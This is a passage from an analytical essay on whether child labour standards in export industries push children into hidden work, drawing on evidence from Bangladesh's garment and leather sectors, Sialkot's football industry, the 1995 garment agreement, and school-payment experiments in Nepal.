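The additional children working elsewhere need not be the ones dismissed from export factories. If a dismissed girl takes a servant's job and the child who held it goes to school, the number of children working elsewhere does not change. It rises by one if the dismissed girl stays at home and her younger brother starts breaking bricks. In Basu and Van's model, a ban on a small share of employers has a leakage rate of 100 per cent, meaning that all the child work it displaces continues in other firms. A rate above 100 per cent means that the ban increases child work overall.

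Total harm can rise even when fewer children work. If each factory job does one unit of harm, the standard removes 1,000 units. The 600 new jobs cancel out that gain if each does about 1.67 units of harm. In general, total harm rises if the new work is more than 1/*L* times as harmful as the old, where *L* is the leakage rate. This threshold is about 3.3 times at a leakage rate of 30 per cent, and about 1.1 times at 90 per cent.

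Nobody can measure harm this precisely, because a burned hand and a lost year of school have no common unit. The calculation also treats the 400 children who stop working as unharmed, although their families may have less to eat. It still shows roughly how much worse the hidden work would have to be for total harm to rise.

Concealment makes a standard look more effective than it is. If managers have hidden 300 of the 1,000 children, only 700 have left. With 600 more children working elsewhere, the true leakage rate is 86 per cent, and total harm rises if the new work is more than 1.17 times as harmful as the factory work.

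### Children hidden inside factories

Saleha, the under-age garment worker whose managers hid her from foreign buyers, told Alam that she sometimes spent two or three hours on the roof in the scorching sun. She refused to let him photograph her because she needed the job. The buyers' visits made her day worse but didn't remove her from the factory, and a child who must stay hidden to keep her job can hardly complain about her treatment.

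Saleha was tall for her age and worked with quite a few other under-age children. Factories judged age by size, so a buyer visiting one would see few workers who looked like children, whatever their real ages.

Minors now commonly get work with false identity documents, according to Kliuha, Bosatta and Schwarz's *Forced labour and child labour in Bangladesh's garment sector* (2025), a joint study by the University of Nottingham's Rights Lab and GoodWeave. One 19-year-old told interviewers that she had started at 17 with a fake birth certificate. UNICEF's *1.2 million more children are subjected to child labor in Bangladesh* (2025) reports that only 47 per cent of Bangladeshi children under five have a birth certificate. Employers will therefore find it hard to check ages for years to come.

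Employers may also hide how they treat workers. A 22-year-old woman said in one of the study's group discussions that her factory did not issue appointment letters because it showed buyers higher salaries than it paid.

### Footballs from Sialkot

The football industry in Sialkot, Pakistan, is the best-known case of a standard that changed where people worked, as it was meant to. The district made about 75 per cent of the world's hand-stitched footballs in the decade to 2008, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008), and families did much of the stitching at home. In 1996 *Life* magazine reported that children were stitching balls for six cents an hour, as Global Issues' *PAKISTAN* (2010) recounts.

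An ILO study from the same year estimated that more than 7,000 children aged 5 to 14, most of them boys, regularly stitched soccer balls. *Soccer Ball Production for Nike in Pakistan* (Siegmann, 2008) cites this estimate and a later one that children earned $0.33 to $0.49 a ball, about a quarter less than adults.

Pakistani manufacturers, the ILO and UNICEF responded with the Atlanta Agreement, which took effect in 1997. It moved all stitching from homes to stitching centres, where ILO monitors could make unannounced visits. Production therefore moved to more visible places, contrary to the backfire argument.

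Bourdillon and colleagues reported that many women could not follow the work and that many of the children took more hazardous jobs. This is displacement, but to calculate a leakage rate, researchers would need to know how many of the 7,000 children stopped stitching and how many more children worked in other trades as a result.

Khan, Munir and Willmott write in *A Dark Side of Institutional Entrepreneurship* (2007) that the campaign eliminated child labour from the football industry. They argue that those in charge solved and reported the problem in a way that drew attention away from the reform's harmful effects. A monitor who counts only child stitchers will record success even if the children's mothers have lost their income.

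Events at Saga Sports, one of Pakistan's largest football makers, cast doubt on whether children had stopped stitching. Nike began buying from Saga in 1996. Saga had a factory in the city and 13 stitching centres, regarded as model facilities, up to 70 kilometres away. Saga employed the stitchers directly, and the centres where Siegmann's interviewees had worked had medical units. But some centres had smaller sub-centres without medical facilities, and Saga also unofficially sent balls to home workshops.

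In November 2006 Nike announced it would end its contract with Saga. It accused Saga of unauthorised subcontracting to home workshops and using child labour, and said Saga had not made changes despite repeated requests. Most of the former workers whom Siegmann interviewed said no under-age children had worked in Saga's own establishments. Other observers confirmed that children had stitched for Saga, mostly in home workshops. Both accounts can be true, since the monitored centres could be free of children while some orders went elsewhere.

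Home stitching was common before the 1997 agreement, so Saga's home workshops may have been a remnant of the old system. But the agreement gave Saga a reason to keep them secret. Saga's case is better evidence that a standard can make existing child labour harder to see than that it moves children into hidden work.

Nike's withdrawal put most of Saga's 8,000 workers out of a job. Nike shifted orders to China and Thailand until a new Pakistani supplier, Silver Star, started production in September 2007 with 850 workers. Silver Star's managers said they had hired about two thirds of Saga's former workers, but that would be more than 5,000 people. Observers thought 10 per cent was realistic, which is close to the maximum possible with a workforce of 850.

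Women fared worst, losing about 80 per cent of the jobs they had held at Saga and its sub-centres, according to Siegmann. Silver Star stitched only at its factory on the edge of the city, which made monitoring easier. Rural women could not work there because their families expected them to do the housework and not to travel far. Some workers and observers said that local pay per ball fell because more stitchers were competing for fewer jobs.

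Nike dropped Saga partly for using home workshops. As a result, a stitcher whom Siegmann calls Sadia went from a Saga sub-centre to a home workshop that supplied another exporter. She worked there with about a dozen others, mostly young unmarried women, for 38 rupees ($0.62) a ball. The women usually finished three balls a day and the men four to six, because the women also had housework. Sadia and her sisters were the only cash earners in their household.

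Siegmann was in Sialkot only briefly, in September 2007, and had no information on what most of the dismissed workers were doing. Her interviews show that Nike's decision moved some adults into less visible work, but they don't show whether it moved children there too. The industry also had problems besides foreign pressure. Buse (2007), in *Balls and Chains*, describes both competitors in the Far East and Western human rights activists as threats to the city's prosperity.

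### Subcontractors to Bangladesh's garment exporters

Bangladeshi garment exporters often subcontract part of an order when they have more work than they can handle. Kliuha and colleagues surveyed 1,974 workers who made clothes for export in and around Dhaka and Chattogram (Chittagong), mostly between December 2023 and July 2024. Of these, 122 were aged 10 to 17. Bangladeshi law allows factory work from age 14, but for no more than five hours a day until age 18. Eleven of the 122 were under 14, and all but one of the 122 worked more than five hours a day.

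Most of the minors worked in factories that foreign buyers are less likely to see:

| Factory's customers | Adults surveyed | Minors surveyed | Minors as a share of the total | Workers with days of 12 hours or more | Workers with a written agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International brands only | 1,214 | 24 | 2% | 13% | 93% |
| Brands and other factories | 432 | 57 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Other factories only | 121 | 40 | 25% | 31% | 55% |

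The researchers chose areas where they expected to find subcontractors and labour abuses, so the shares of minors are not estimates for the whole industry. They also interviewed minors only if a guardian was present, so they would have missed a child like Arif, who lived in the factory in the 1990s. But the difference between the types of factory is large.

Subcontractors also had worse working conditions. Besides the longer days and missing agreements, only 51 per cent of their workers said they could get medical help at work, compared with 93 per cent in factories that supplied only brands. A child who moved from an exporter to a subcontractor would therefore probably be worse off, though these figures do not give a single measure of harm to compare with 1.67.

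But the survey does not show that children made this move. Exporters may have stopped hiring children while subcontractors kept hiring them. Small workshops were already taking subcontracted orders unnoticed in the early 1990s. Kliuha and colleagues mostly explain subcontracting by low prices, short deadlines and seasonal peaks, all of which would exist without labour standards. But they also think stricter scrutiny of the big exporters helps young workers stay hidden in other factories.

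Comparing Dhaka with Chattogram gives a rough test of whether stricter monitoring pushes children into subcontracting. The Bangladesh Labour Foundation, which helped to carry out the survey, says that monitoring is stricter in Dhaka. If it pushed children into subcontracting, they should make up a larger share of workers at subcontractors there. In both cities, minors were about a quarter of the workers surveyed at factories that did only subcontracted work. This does not suggest that monitoring had that effect, but the survey included only 40 minors at such factories, so the similarity could easily be due to chance.

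A comparison over time also suggests that children did not move to subcontractors on a large scale. In the 1991 survey, 13.2 per cent of garment workers were aged 10 to 14. In the recent sample, 26 of 1,974 workers (1.3 per cent) were in that age group, even though the researchers looked for places with child workers and included subcontractors. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but younger children seem to have become much rarer in export production as a whole. However, the industry has grown to about four million workers. If 1.3 per cent of them were aged 10 to 14, that would be about 50,000 children, roughly as many as people feared would lose their jobs in 1992.

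RMG Bangladesh reported that industry leaders called the study's findings baseless. These leaders have an interest in what foreign buyers believe. Even if the study's choice of areas was biased, that would not explain the 24 minors in factories that worked only for international brands.

Buyers can make subcontracting less visible by punishing it. Saga lost a contract for sending work out, and a supplier who expects the same has good reason not to mention its subcontractors. Kliuha and colleagues recommend that buyers reward suppliers for disclosing their subcontractors and approve small production units faster.

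### Garment work at home

Home workers are the hardest to inspect. Kliuha and colleagues found 75 adults and one minor who sewed or embroidered at home for exporters. The minor, a 14-year-old girl, worked about five hours a day, 20 days a month. She finished 20 pieces a day at 4 taka each, earning 1,600 taka a month (about $14). Most minors in the factories earned between 6,000 and 10,000 taka, but they worked far longer hours. Another 14-year-old girl said in a group discussion that working at home let her stay in school.

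For the adult women, less visible work was not clearly worse than factory work. They generally liked the flexible hours and felt safer from abuse than in a factory, but the work was irregular and badly paid. Some worried about fires or had pain in their eyes and necks.

This is weak evidence about children. The researchers found home workers by asking each one to refer them to others, and people may not think of a daughter who helps her mother for an hour after school as a worker. The study was also the researchers' first look at home work for these exporters, so it has no earlier figure to show whether such work has grown.

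### Workshops that supply the home market

Foreign buyers have no influence over how clothes for the Bangladeshi market are made. Many of these clothes come from Keraniganj, just outside Dhaka. In The Daily Star's *Children toil in sweatshops*, the head of a local trade association said that about 200,000 people worked in some 10,000 small factories there. The article describes damp, badly ventilated rooms with 10 to 20 workers each, most of them children. A union official estimated that more than 11,000 children worked in the area, but said that no authority monitored the factories. The Dhaka Tribune later visited a six-storey garment market in South Keraniganj and found dozens of children aged 8 to 12 at work. In one shop, all three workers were 11 or 12.

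Official figures are lower. A 2023 government survey of workplaces found 38,008 children doing hazardous work in five sectors, according to The Financial Express' *Child labour rises, with over 1.0m in hazardous work* (2024). Local tailoring and garment work ranked fourth, so it accounted for at most a quarter of the total, or about 9,500 children nationwide. That is fewer than the union official's estimate for Keraniganj alone, though the two figures come from different years and may not count the same children.

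Boys made up 97.6 per cent of the children in the five sectors, which also include car repair, welding and leather shoes. Most of the children whom garment factories dismissed in the 1990s were girls, as were 83 per cent of the minors in the recent garment study. If export standards had driven large numbers of garment girls into these trades, the survey should have included more girls. It would have missed any who went into domestic service or unpaid work at home.

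Another, simpler explanation for child labour in Keraniganj is that the workshops make cheap clothes for poor customers, so their owners would want cheap labour whatever foreign buyers demanded. In 2022 the government added informal and local tailoring to its list of hazardous jobs, which are banned for anyone under 18. But the US Department of Labor's *Child Labor and Forced Labor Reports* describe a slow legal process and fines too low to deter employers.

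The leather industry has a similar divide. In February 2021 Bangladesh's labour minister said the formal leather sector was free of child labour. A few months later, researchers found children in 96 per cent of the processes in the informal leather supply chain, according to the Farm Transparency Project's *Bangladesh leather tanneries and slaughterhouses*. Children aged 7 to 17 worked 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week, in jobs such as skinning animals and dyeing.

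In *The Domestic Market and its Relationship to the Worst Forms of Child*, Maksud, Sayed and Hossain (2024) report on a survey of 158 small leather businesses that employed children. The survey was part of CLARISSA, a programme on child labour in Asia led by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain. Most of the businesses sold only to the home market, but a considerable number sold abroad, directly or through other firms. The researchers point out that prices are lower in the home market, rules for global supply chains do not apply there, and politicians have little to gain from acting because the country's export position is not at stake.

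All 158 businesses in the survey employed children, so it cannot show whether businesses that sell domestically are more likely to employ children than those that export. If most small leather workshops sell domestically anyway, most of those with child workers will too. The survey also gives no earlier figure for comparison.

In a survey of Dhaka's slums, CLARISSA (2022) says that the labour ministry's weak commitment to tackling hazardous child labour in hidden and informal workplaces pushes the worst forms into unregulated areas. This attributes the push to domestic neglect rather than to a foreign standard driving children out of export work. In openDemocracy's *The dangerous lives of Dhaka's child leather workers*, CLARISSA's researchers write that branded production has become better regulated while informal workshops "continue" to use children at every stage. On this account, child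 labour in the workshops largely predates the better regulation of branded production.

### What national surveys can detect

Inspections of export factories in Bangladesh increased after the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 garment workers, but the national rate of child labour barely changed. According to the preface to the Bangladesh Bureau of Statistics' *National Child Labour Survey Bangladesh*, 4.4 per cent of children aged 5 to 17 were in child labour in 2022, compared with 4.3 per cent in 2013. The share in hazardous work fell from 3.2 to 2.7 per cent. Non-hazardous child labour rose by 69 per cent, as Prothom Alo's *Child labour in non-hazardous work surges by 69 per cent* reports.

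If export standards had pushed very large numbers of children into more dangerous jobs, hazardous work should have risen. But national totals are too coarse to show a shift as small as the one that followed the dismissals of the 1990s. More than a third of the country's child labourers work in farming, forestry or fishing, so a change in farm work alone could hide a shift of that size.

UNICEF reports that a newer household survey found 9.2 per cent of children in child labour in 2025, up from 6.8 per cent in 2019, an increase of about 1.2 million children. These rates are not comparable with the 2022 figure because the 2022 survey counted 12- and 13-year-olds in non-hazardous jobs only if they worked at least 25 hours a week, whereas the international threshold is 14 hours.

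The increase since 2019 is far too large to come from export factories alone, as it would equal nearly a third of the garment industry's entire workforce. According to IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026), child labour was also below the national rate in Dhaka and Chittagong, the divisions with most of the export garment industry, and highest in Rajshahi, at 12.4 per cent. These lower rates do not rule out movement from factories to less visible work within the garment districts, because factory wages may reduce child labour there at the same time.

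Researchers could test for displacement more directly by interviewing child workers in small workshops. They could ask where the children worked before, why they left, and whether an export factory had ever turned them away. They could also ask the workshop owners when they first employed children and when they first took orders from an exporter.

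## Schools, stipends and other provision for children who lose their jobs

Whether a dismissed child ends up in a hidden workshop depends partly on the help she gets when she leaves the factory. The children whom Bangladeshi garment factories dismissed in 1993 had few other means of support. The 1995 agreement was meant to provide better for those who were still working.

### The terms of the 1995 agreement

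Under the agreement, the signatories would survey the factories to find every worker under 14, place these children in special schools, pay each of them 300 taka a month (about $7.50) while they attended, and monitor the factories to prevent them from hiring more children. Owners promised not to dismiss any child before the survey was complete and a school place was ready.

Owners also agreed to offer each child's job to a qualified adult in the family. A mother who replaced a daughter earning 500 taka a month would have earned more at the legal minimum of 930, but the offer was no help if she already had a job.

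UNICEF and the BGMEA paid for the schools, and the ILO and the BGMEA paid for the stipends. The BGMEA committed about $1 million in all. The American government gave about $2.1 million between 1995 and 2001, mainly for monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor*, a summary of the project. Italian and Norwegian donors later added money for training and small loans. The summary lists no clothing retailer among the contributors, although fear of losing retailers' orders had helped cause the dismissals.

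The project covered only members of the BGMEA, although an official called it the first attempt to eliminate child labour from an entire industrial sector in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Labor Department Funds Grant On Eradication of Child Labor* (1996). Reja (2017), in *Elimination of Child Labor in the Garment Industry Bangladesh*, a master's thesis that draws on 2004 evaluations by UNICEF and the ILO, points out that unregistered workshops took subcontracted orders from these members but were outside the monitoring system. The agreement also came too late for children who had lost their jobs before the survey.

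### Late schools and small payments

The signatories had planned to move all the children into school by 31 October 1995, but the first school did not open until January 1996. By August the schools had enrolled 2,200 children, and by October more than 4,000. The US Embassy set a new deadline of October 1996, but a search of the factories before then still found 5,674 under-age workers.

Children who kept their jobs while they waited lost no income from the delay. But Reja argues that the slow start led others to leave and look for work elsewhere. A child who left a factory in late 1995 had no project school to go to.

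The stipend was also less than almost any garment worker earned:

| Child's earlier monthly pay | Source | Share replaced by the stipend | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 taka (helper) | Alam | 60% | 200 taka |
| 1,000 taka | Reja | 30% | 700 taka |
| 2,200 taka (machine operator, with overtime) | Alam | 14% | 1,900 taka |

Shahjahan, the boy who combined one of the special schools with a job in a tailoring shop, therefore made a sensible choice given these terms. The Bangladesh Rural Advancement Committee (BRAC), one of the two charities that ran the schools, normally taught for only two and a half hours a day, which left plenty of time for a job. A girl who had been earning 2,200 taka had little financial reason to accept a place at all.

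According to the evaluations quoted by Reja, some children also stayed away because there was no project school nearby, or because they had never heard of the schools or the stipend. Among those who enrolled, late or missing payments were a key reason for dropping out. The partners had also promised extra food for the pupils but found no donor to pay for it.

The industry could have afforded a larger stipend. Paying 10,000 children 300 taka a month cost about $900,000 a year. Replacing a helper's full wage of 500 taka would have cost $1.5 million, or less than 0.1 per cent of the country's garment exports in 1994–95. The American clothing company Levi Strauss already had a more generous arrangement at two of its Bangladeshi suppliers, where under-age workers received full wages and benefits while they attended school, until they could return to their jobs at 14.

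### What the monitors found

From December 1996, twelve teams inspected the factories. Each team had two monitors from the ILO, one from the government and one from the BGMEA. The BGMEA kept out trade unions and charities on the grounds that they lacked objectivity. The teams were to visit factories with a clean record every four months, those with a recent violation every month, and a middle group at an interval in between. In 1997 only 42 per cent of factories were in the top grade. With some 2,500 member factories, each team had to make at least four visits every working day to keep to the schedule, so the teams probably fell behind.

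*Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry and Providing Education*, an account by the human rights training project New Tactics, reports that the share of factories where monitors found child workers fell from about 42.5 per cent in 1995 to 4.5 per cent in 2000. UNICEF put the 1995 share at half, but it counted 1,821 factories and New Tactics counted about 2,100, so both sources imply that roughly 900 factories had child workers. The later evaluations give 7 per cent for 2001 and about 1 per cent for 2003.

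These figures could exaggerate the fall, since managers had practice in hiding children from visitors. The figures also lack a comparison group of unmonitored BGMEA factories, and the industry had begun dismissing children before the monitoring started. But the small share of 10- to 14-year-olds in the recent survey of garment workers suggests that most of the decline was real.

Losing export orders was a much larger risk to factories than being fined, and fear of fines can hardly explain why they complied with the agreement. Its backers proposed a penalty of $1,000 for a violation, but the BGMEA would accept only $100, about what a factory saved in nine months by employing one child instead of an adult.

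The monitors checked only for child labour, not for wages or working conditions. According to New Tactics, this narrow role and the inspectors' habit of advising rather than policing won some trust from owners. The narrow role also meant that the monitors did not deal with cases such as a 14-year-old working illegally long hours.

### How many children the schools reached

Monitors had identified 27,951 child workers by the end of 2001, nearly three times the 9,546 found in the initial survey. Either the survey missed most of the children, or factories kept hiring children despite the agreement, or monitors counted some children again who moved between factories.

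The U.S. Department of Labor reports that the project "withdrew" almost the same number of children, 27,923, from hazardous work. Only 8,517, or 30 per cent, enrolled in the schools, according to the ILO figures that Reja quotes. New Tactics gives a slightly higher figure of more than 9,740 children in 353 schools by May 1998, or about a third. So most of the children the project counted as a success left their jobs without entering its schools.

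Not all the children who stayed out of the schools had refused a place, because those over 13 and those who already had some primary schooling were not always eligible. If the 50,000 children whom factories are thought to have dismissed earlier are included, the schools took in roughly one in nine of all the children who lost garment jobs. The share is higher if some children appear in both totals, but it was clearly a small minority.

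Job training reached even fewer children. To qualify, a child had to be at least 13 and to have attended a project school regularly for two years. The ILO and UNICEF asked for Italian money for training and loans in June 1997 and got approval in December 1999. A child who was 12 when the agreement was signed would have been 16 by then. The program trained 2,692 children and gave small loans to 451 families. Boys and girls got almost equal numbers of training places, although most of the child workers were girls.

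### The second agreement and what happened to the children

The partners signed a second, one-year agreement in the summer of 2000, and related projects continued until 2003. Its main aim was to create a permanent monitoring system that the BGMEA or another body could take over. It kept the schools and training but ended the monthly stipend. The ILO's later projects elsewhere also left out stipends, because of their cost according to New Tactics, and instead offered families training and credit, though a loan that may eventually raise a family's income does not immediately replace a child's lost wage.

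Management had weakened by then. The steering committee had met 26 times by October 1996, but it met only three or four times a year from 1997 to 1999. It met for the last time in April 2000, before the second agreement began.

The 2004 evaluations, as Reja quotes them, found that most families whose children moved from the factories to the schools lost significant income. This finding supports part of the backfire argument's third step, because even families who received help lost income. It does not show whether siblings went to work to make up the loss.

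The evaluations are more cautious than UNICEF's 1997 report about the children dismissed before the agreement. They describe "much speculation at the time" that many had gone into more hazardous work, including prostitution, and note that this belief had persisted. They evidently did not treat the earlier follow-up visits as conclusive. The project could not settle the question either, because it did not test a system for tracking former child workers until its third phase, which began in 2001.

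### Letting children combine work and school

Negotiators considered allowing children over 11 to combine work with school, but the signed agreement required everyone under 14 to leave the factories.

The rejected version, which combined school with half-day work, would have suited poor families better. A helper would have had 550 taka a month, 250 from work and 300 from the stipend, instead of the stipend alone. That was slightly more than her old full-time wage. She would also have stayed in a workplace that monitors visited, with less reason to look for a second job in an unmonitored one.

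Michael Bourdillon, Deborah Levison, William Myers and Ben White argue more broadly for regulated work, with the law judging a job by its effect on the child rather than by the child's age. A general minimum age forbids harmless and useful work along with harmful work, and a child whose job is illegal cannot easily complain to an inspector or join a union. In their view, a ban can therefore remove legal protection from the children who need it most.

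Organisations of working children have asked for much the same thing. At a 1996 meeting in Kundapur, India, delegates from three continents opposed boycotts of goods made by children and called for dignified work with hours that left time for education and leisure. A year earlier, working children from nine West African countries had met in Bamako, Mali, and listed twelve rights, including the right to learn a trade and to be safe at work, but not a right to school as a child's main activity.

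These views deserve weight because the delegates knew the work firsthand, but they were probably not typical. A street vendor can attend a meeting more easily than a maid who is locked in a flat. The Bamako children also did not speak for those in Bangladesh, where most working children interviewed for UNICEF wanted to go to school.

The ILO replies that Convention 138 already allows light work from age 12 or 13, and that the general minimum age exists so that children can finish compulsory schooling. When Bolivia let younger children work in 2014, the ILO's supervisory experts objected that the convention allows countries to raise their minimum age but not lower it. Child work in Bolivia then fell, though probably because of inspections.

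Because of the light-work rule, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A 12-year-old who trimmed threads for a few hours after school might have met the rule's conditions. But a factory that followed the rejected version would still have broken Bangladeshi law and could have lost its American customers.

Enforcing a half-day limit is the harder problem, because a monitor who sees a child in a factory in the afternoon cannot tell whether the child also worked all morning. Nearly all the minors in the recent garment survey worked longer than the legal limit of five hours a day. Half-day work might have been better for many children in 1995, but judging by the survey, owners would often have made them work full days.

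It is still an open question in Bangladesh whether garment work by girls under 18 should be reformed instead of eradicated. An opinion article in The Himalayan Times raises this question and reports that 28 per cent of 861 working girls under 18 had garment jobs. For girls aged 14 and over, reform would mostly mean applying the existing limits on hours and hazards.

### Experiments with payments for schooling

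Nobody can tell how many pupils in the Bangladeshi schools would have gone to school anyway. An experiment in Nepal avoids that problem. GoodWeave, as the carpet label Rugmark is now called, identified 660 children aged 10 to 16 whose parents or guardians worked in 101 export carpet workshops in the Kathmandu Valley. Edmonds and Shrestha (2013), in *Fighting Child Labor through Education*, report what happened when researchers divided them at random into three equal groups:

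- One group received nothing.
- The second could claim up to 3,950 rupees ($55) for a year's school fees, books and uniforms.
- The third received the same scholarship, plus 1,000 rupees ($14) for each month in which the child attended at least 80 per cent of school days.

The scholarship alone had no lasting effect on attendance, even within the school year. Boys' families would have spent about three quarters of the money on school anyway. Girls' families would have spent only a tenth of it that way, but girls' attendance rose only while the payments lasted.

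The monthly payment made a large difference. The published version of *You get what you pay for* (Edmonds and Shrestha, 2014) reports that the combined support raised attendance by 11 per cent, cut the grade failure rate by 46 per cent and cut carpet weaving by 48 per cent. Weaving among girls almost stopped. But the researchers found no remaining effect on work or schooling 15 months after the payments ended.

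This suggests that the Bangladeshi partners were right to offer a stipend but expected too much from schools without one. But the comparison is probably too favourable to Bangladesh, because the Nepalese payment added to what families already had, while the Bangladeshi stipend replaced only part of a wage they had just lost. Edmonds and Shrestha also caution that a one-year experiment provides little evidence about support that lasts longer.

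Wider research also supports payments. The ILO's *Meta-analysis of the effects of interventions on child labour* combined 41 evaluations of different measures. According to a summary by the International Cocoa Initiative, cash transfers seem quite successful at reducing the chance that a child works, whether or not parents have to meet conditions to receive them. Conditional payments have been studied much more than unconditional ones. CLEAR's *Child Labor Synthesis*, a review for the US Department of Labor, includes 42 studies of conditional payments and 13 of unconditional ones.

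Transfers can also increase child labour. A family that buys a sewing machine with the money has more work for a child to do at home, and a child who starts school may work to pay for costs that the transfer does not cover. IZA World of Labor's *Can cash transfers reduce child labor?* describes both effects and notes that school attendance usually rises by more than child labour falls, which means that many children combine school with work. The review also warns that small payments may not end a family's reliance on a child's earnings, which fits the experience with payments of 300 taka.

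Payments will also do little if the school is bad. Hickson (2003), in *Education as a Preventive Strategy against Child Labour*, evaluated a UNICEF programme in 30 countries and concluded that education is an adequate alternative to work only if it is accessible, affordable, safe and of good quality. Beatings and discrimination at school can push children into work. The programme's records were too patchy to show how much it had achieved overall.

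### What companies should do when they find a child worker

After the experience in Bangladesh, UNICEF proposed that governments considering sanctions use a child-impact assessment "at the point of application", followed by constant monitoring of the long-term effects. That assessment would have come too late for the child garment workers, who lost their jobs because of the threat of the Harkin Bill, which never took effect. Preventing this threat effect would require assessing the likely harm and preparing help for the children before a bill or boycott is announced.

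Guidance for companies has since moved in the same direction. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call on a company that has caused or contributed to harm to help put it right, and to consider the harm that dropping a supplier might do. The OECD's 2017 guidance for garment and footwear companies applies this approach to child labour and also covers subcontractors and home workers. A buyer that finds a 12-year-old sewing should therefore make sure that she leaves work for school and that her family can manage without her wage.

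Older children can sometimes keep their jobs. All the minors interviewed for the recent Bangladeshi study were working illegally, but most were at least 14, according to texfash's *New Report Reveals Worker Exploitation Rife in Hidden, Subcontracted Tiers*. If the work is not hazardous, a factory can cut such a worker's hours to the legal limit instead of dismissing her. Buyers who only demand her removal repeat the mistake made in 1993, when the threat of a US import ban led Bangladeshi garment factories to dismiss child workers.

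The European Union has turned part of this guidance into law. Under its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, a large company must look for child labour among its suppliers and act on what it finds. Before suspending a supplier, the company must consider whether the suspension would cause clearly more severe harm than the abuse itself. If it would, the company need not suspend the supplier. Amendments in 2026 limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, which do not have to comply until July 2029.

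The directive requires a company to provide a remedy if it caused the harm, alone or jointly. If only the supplier caused it, the buyer may help but does not have to. A child found working in a subcontractor's workshop could therefore still depend on a foreign buyer's goodwill for her stipend.

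## Whether outside pressure speeds or delays reform

Campaigners respond to the argument that foreign pressure backfired by saying that, without it, Bangladesh's child garment workers would have had no schools, stipends or inspectors. Critics answer that children lost their jobs because of the pressure. Both can be right, because the pressure could have changed the factories and helped later children while harming the first children it affected. A girl who lost her job in 1993 and then married got no benefit from a school that opened in 1996, but a girl who was six in 1993 may have stayed in school because the factories had stopped hiring ten-year-olds.

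### The campaigners' case

Michael Nielsen (2005) argues that without the Harkin Bill, talks about the child workers might never have begun, and that without the 1995 boycott call, the BGMEA would probably not have signed the agreement. The order of events best supports his claim about the boycott. The BGMEA's members had just rejected a draft agreement, but the association resumed talks within twelve days of the call. A year earlier, while the bill was in committee, the association had opened only one small school and clinic.

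It is harder to show that the talks depended on the bill, because reporters and retailers were also taking an interest in the factories. Foreign Policy In Focus, which supports trade measures against child labour, similarly reports that plans for the Rugmark carpet label made little progress until Indian exporters began to worry about losing the American market. The exporters then joined charities and UNICEF in launching the label.

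Nielsen also rejects the idea that activists only wanted the children removed from their jobs. The activists had proposed schools in December 1992, around the time of the first dismissals and most of a year before the largest wave of dismissals. In his view, blaming the critics of child labour shifted responsibility away from the employers, the foreign buyers and the government.

### Trust between the negotiators

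UNICEF concluded that the bill was well intended but had gone wrong. Save the Children, an international charity, also favoured a gradual approach, according to Bhattacharya. Bissell and Sobhan claim that trust between the parties achieved more than pressure. New Tactics reports that the BGMEA and the ILO stressed the need for employers' cooperation. Inspectors could hardly have regularly visited some 2,500 factories without it.

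Bissell knew the negotiators well but had ties to both sides of the partnership. She had managed UNICEF projects on child labour, and in June 1998 the University of Queensland (1998) reported that the BGMEA had recently appointed her as a senior adviser.

The boycott call probably explains why the BGMEA returned to the talks so quickly after its members had voted no. Trust probably helps to explain why it signed with the ILO and UNICEF rather than with AAFLI, the American union body that had called for the boycott, and why owners later let monitors in. Pressure without an agreed plan for the children had led to the mass dismissals of autumn 1993.

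### Who was responsible for the dismissals

The owner himself chose to dismiss ten-year-old Arif without notice. UNICEF argues that there would be no child labour if employers were not prepared to exploit children, whom they can pay less and who are less likely to organise. The Bangladeshi government had left its own law largely unenforced and spent only $2 per person a year on basic education, compared with $9 in India and $128 in Malaysia. UNICEF also holds the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund partly responsible, because governments often cut spending on schools to meet these lenders' conditions.

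The campaigners still bear some of the blame. Harkin reintroduced his bill in March 1993, after a Dhaka newspaper had warned that many children would lose their jobs. Someone who can foresee that a threat will lead others to harm children has a duty to reduce that harm, even if the others are more to blame. The activists' proposal for schools counts in their favour, but it could not replace the children's wages. The children needed a funded place to go before the factories had a reason to dismiss them.

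Harkin's moral argument was about complicity. He said in the Congressional Record that American importers had become part of the problem by providing a market for goods made by children, and he called for an end to "our participation in it". An import ban would end that participation even if every dismissed child went on to break bricks, so anyone whose main concern is the children's lives needs to consider what they do after they are dismissed.

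Supporters of trade measures sometimes answered this worry by describing the worst abuses. *The Impact of Child Labor on Free Trade* (1997), the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, includes a statement that rejects as too abstract the claim that poor families must choose between child labour and starvation, and instead describes children branded or blinded by their masters. Such cases justify urgent rescue, but they are a poor guide to what should happen to children who do ordinary work for wages, such as trimming threads.

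One of the dismissed children, an orphan named Moyna who had supported her grandmother, told Alam that people despised children like her for being poor and uneducated, and that this was why they "shut the factories down".

### The charge of disguised protectionism

Many Bangladeshis saw the bill as an attempt to protect American producers from cheaper imports. Developing countries had reason to be suspicious. Bhattacharya reports that in 1992 trade barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas, affected more than a fifth of developing countries' non-fuel exports to rich ones, about twice the share for trade among rich countries. The United States already had quotas on most of the types of garment it bought from Bangladesh. In January 1995 labour ministers from the Non-Aligned Movement and other developing countries declared any link between trade and labour standards "totally unacceptable".

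Bhattacharya's best evidence of a protectionist motive is the 1993 bill's statement about protecting adult jobs in the United States. He also notes that trade unions from rich countries joined the campaign at a time of high unemployment, and asks why the campaign concentrated on export factories when most children worked elsewhere, often in worse conditions. He concedes that such a motive is "very difficult to prove".

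Some of his objections have innocent explanations. Campaigners may have focused on export factories rather than farms because Americans can refuse to buy a shirt but have no such power over a Bangladeshi farm. He also asks why campaigners singled out child labour and neglected wages, safety and union rights, yet his own article mentions two Dutch campaigners who visited Bangladesh to review garment workers' pay and conditions. Since 1984 the United States had also tied some trade preferences to broader workers' rights, including the right to organise.

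The likely economic effects also count against the charge. Replacing the children with adults would have cost less than 1 per cent of the value of Bangladesh's clothing exports to the United States, so an industry that complied would have remained almost as competitive. If the industry had not complied, buyers would probably have turned to other Asian countries, which would have done little for garment workers in the United States.

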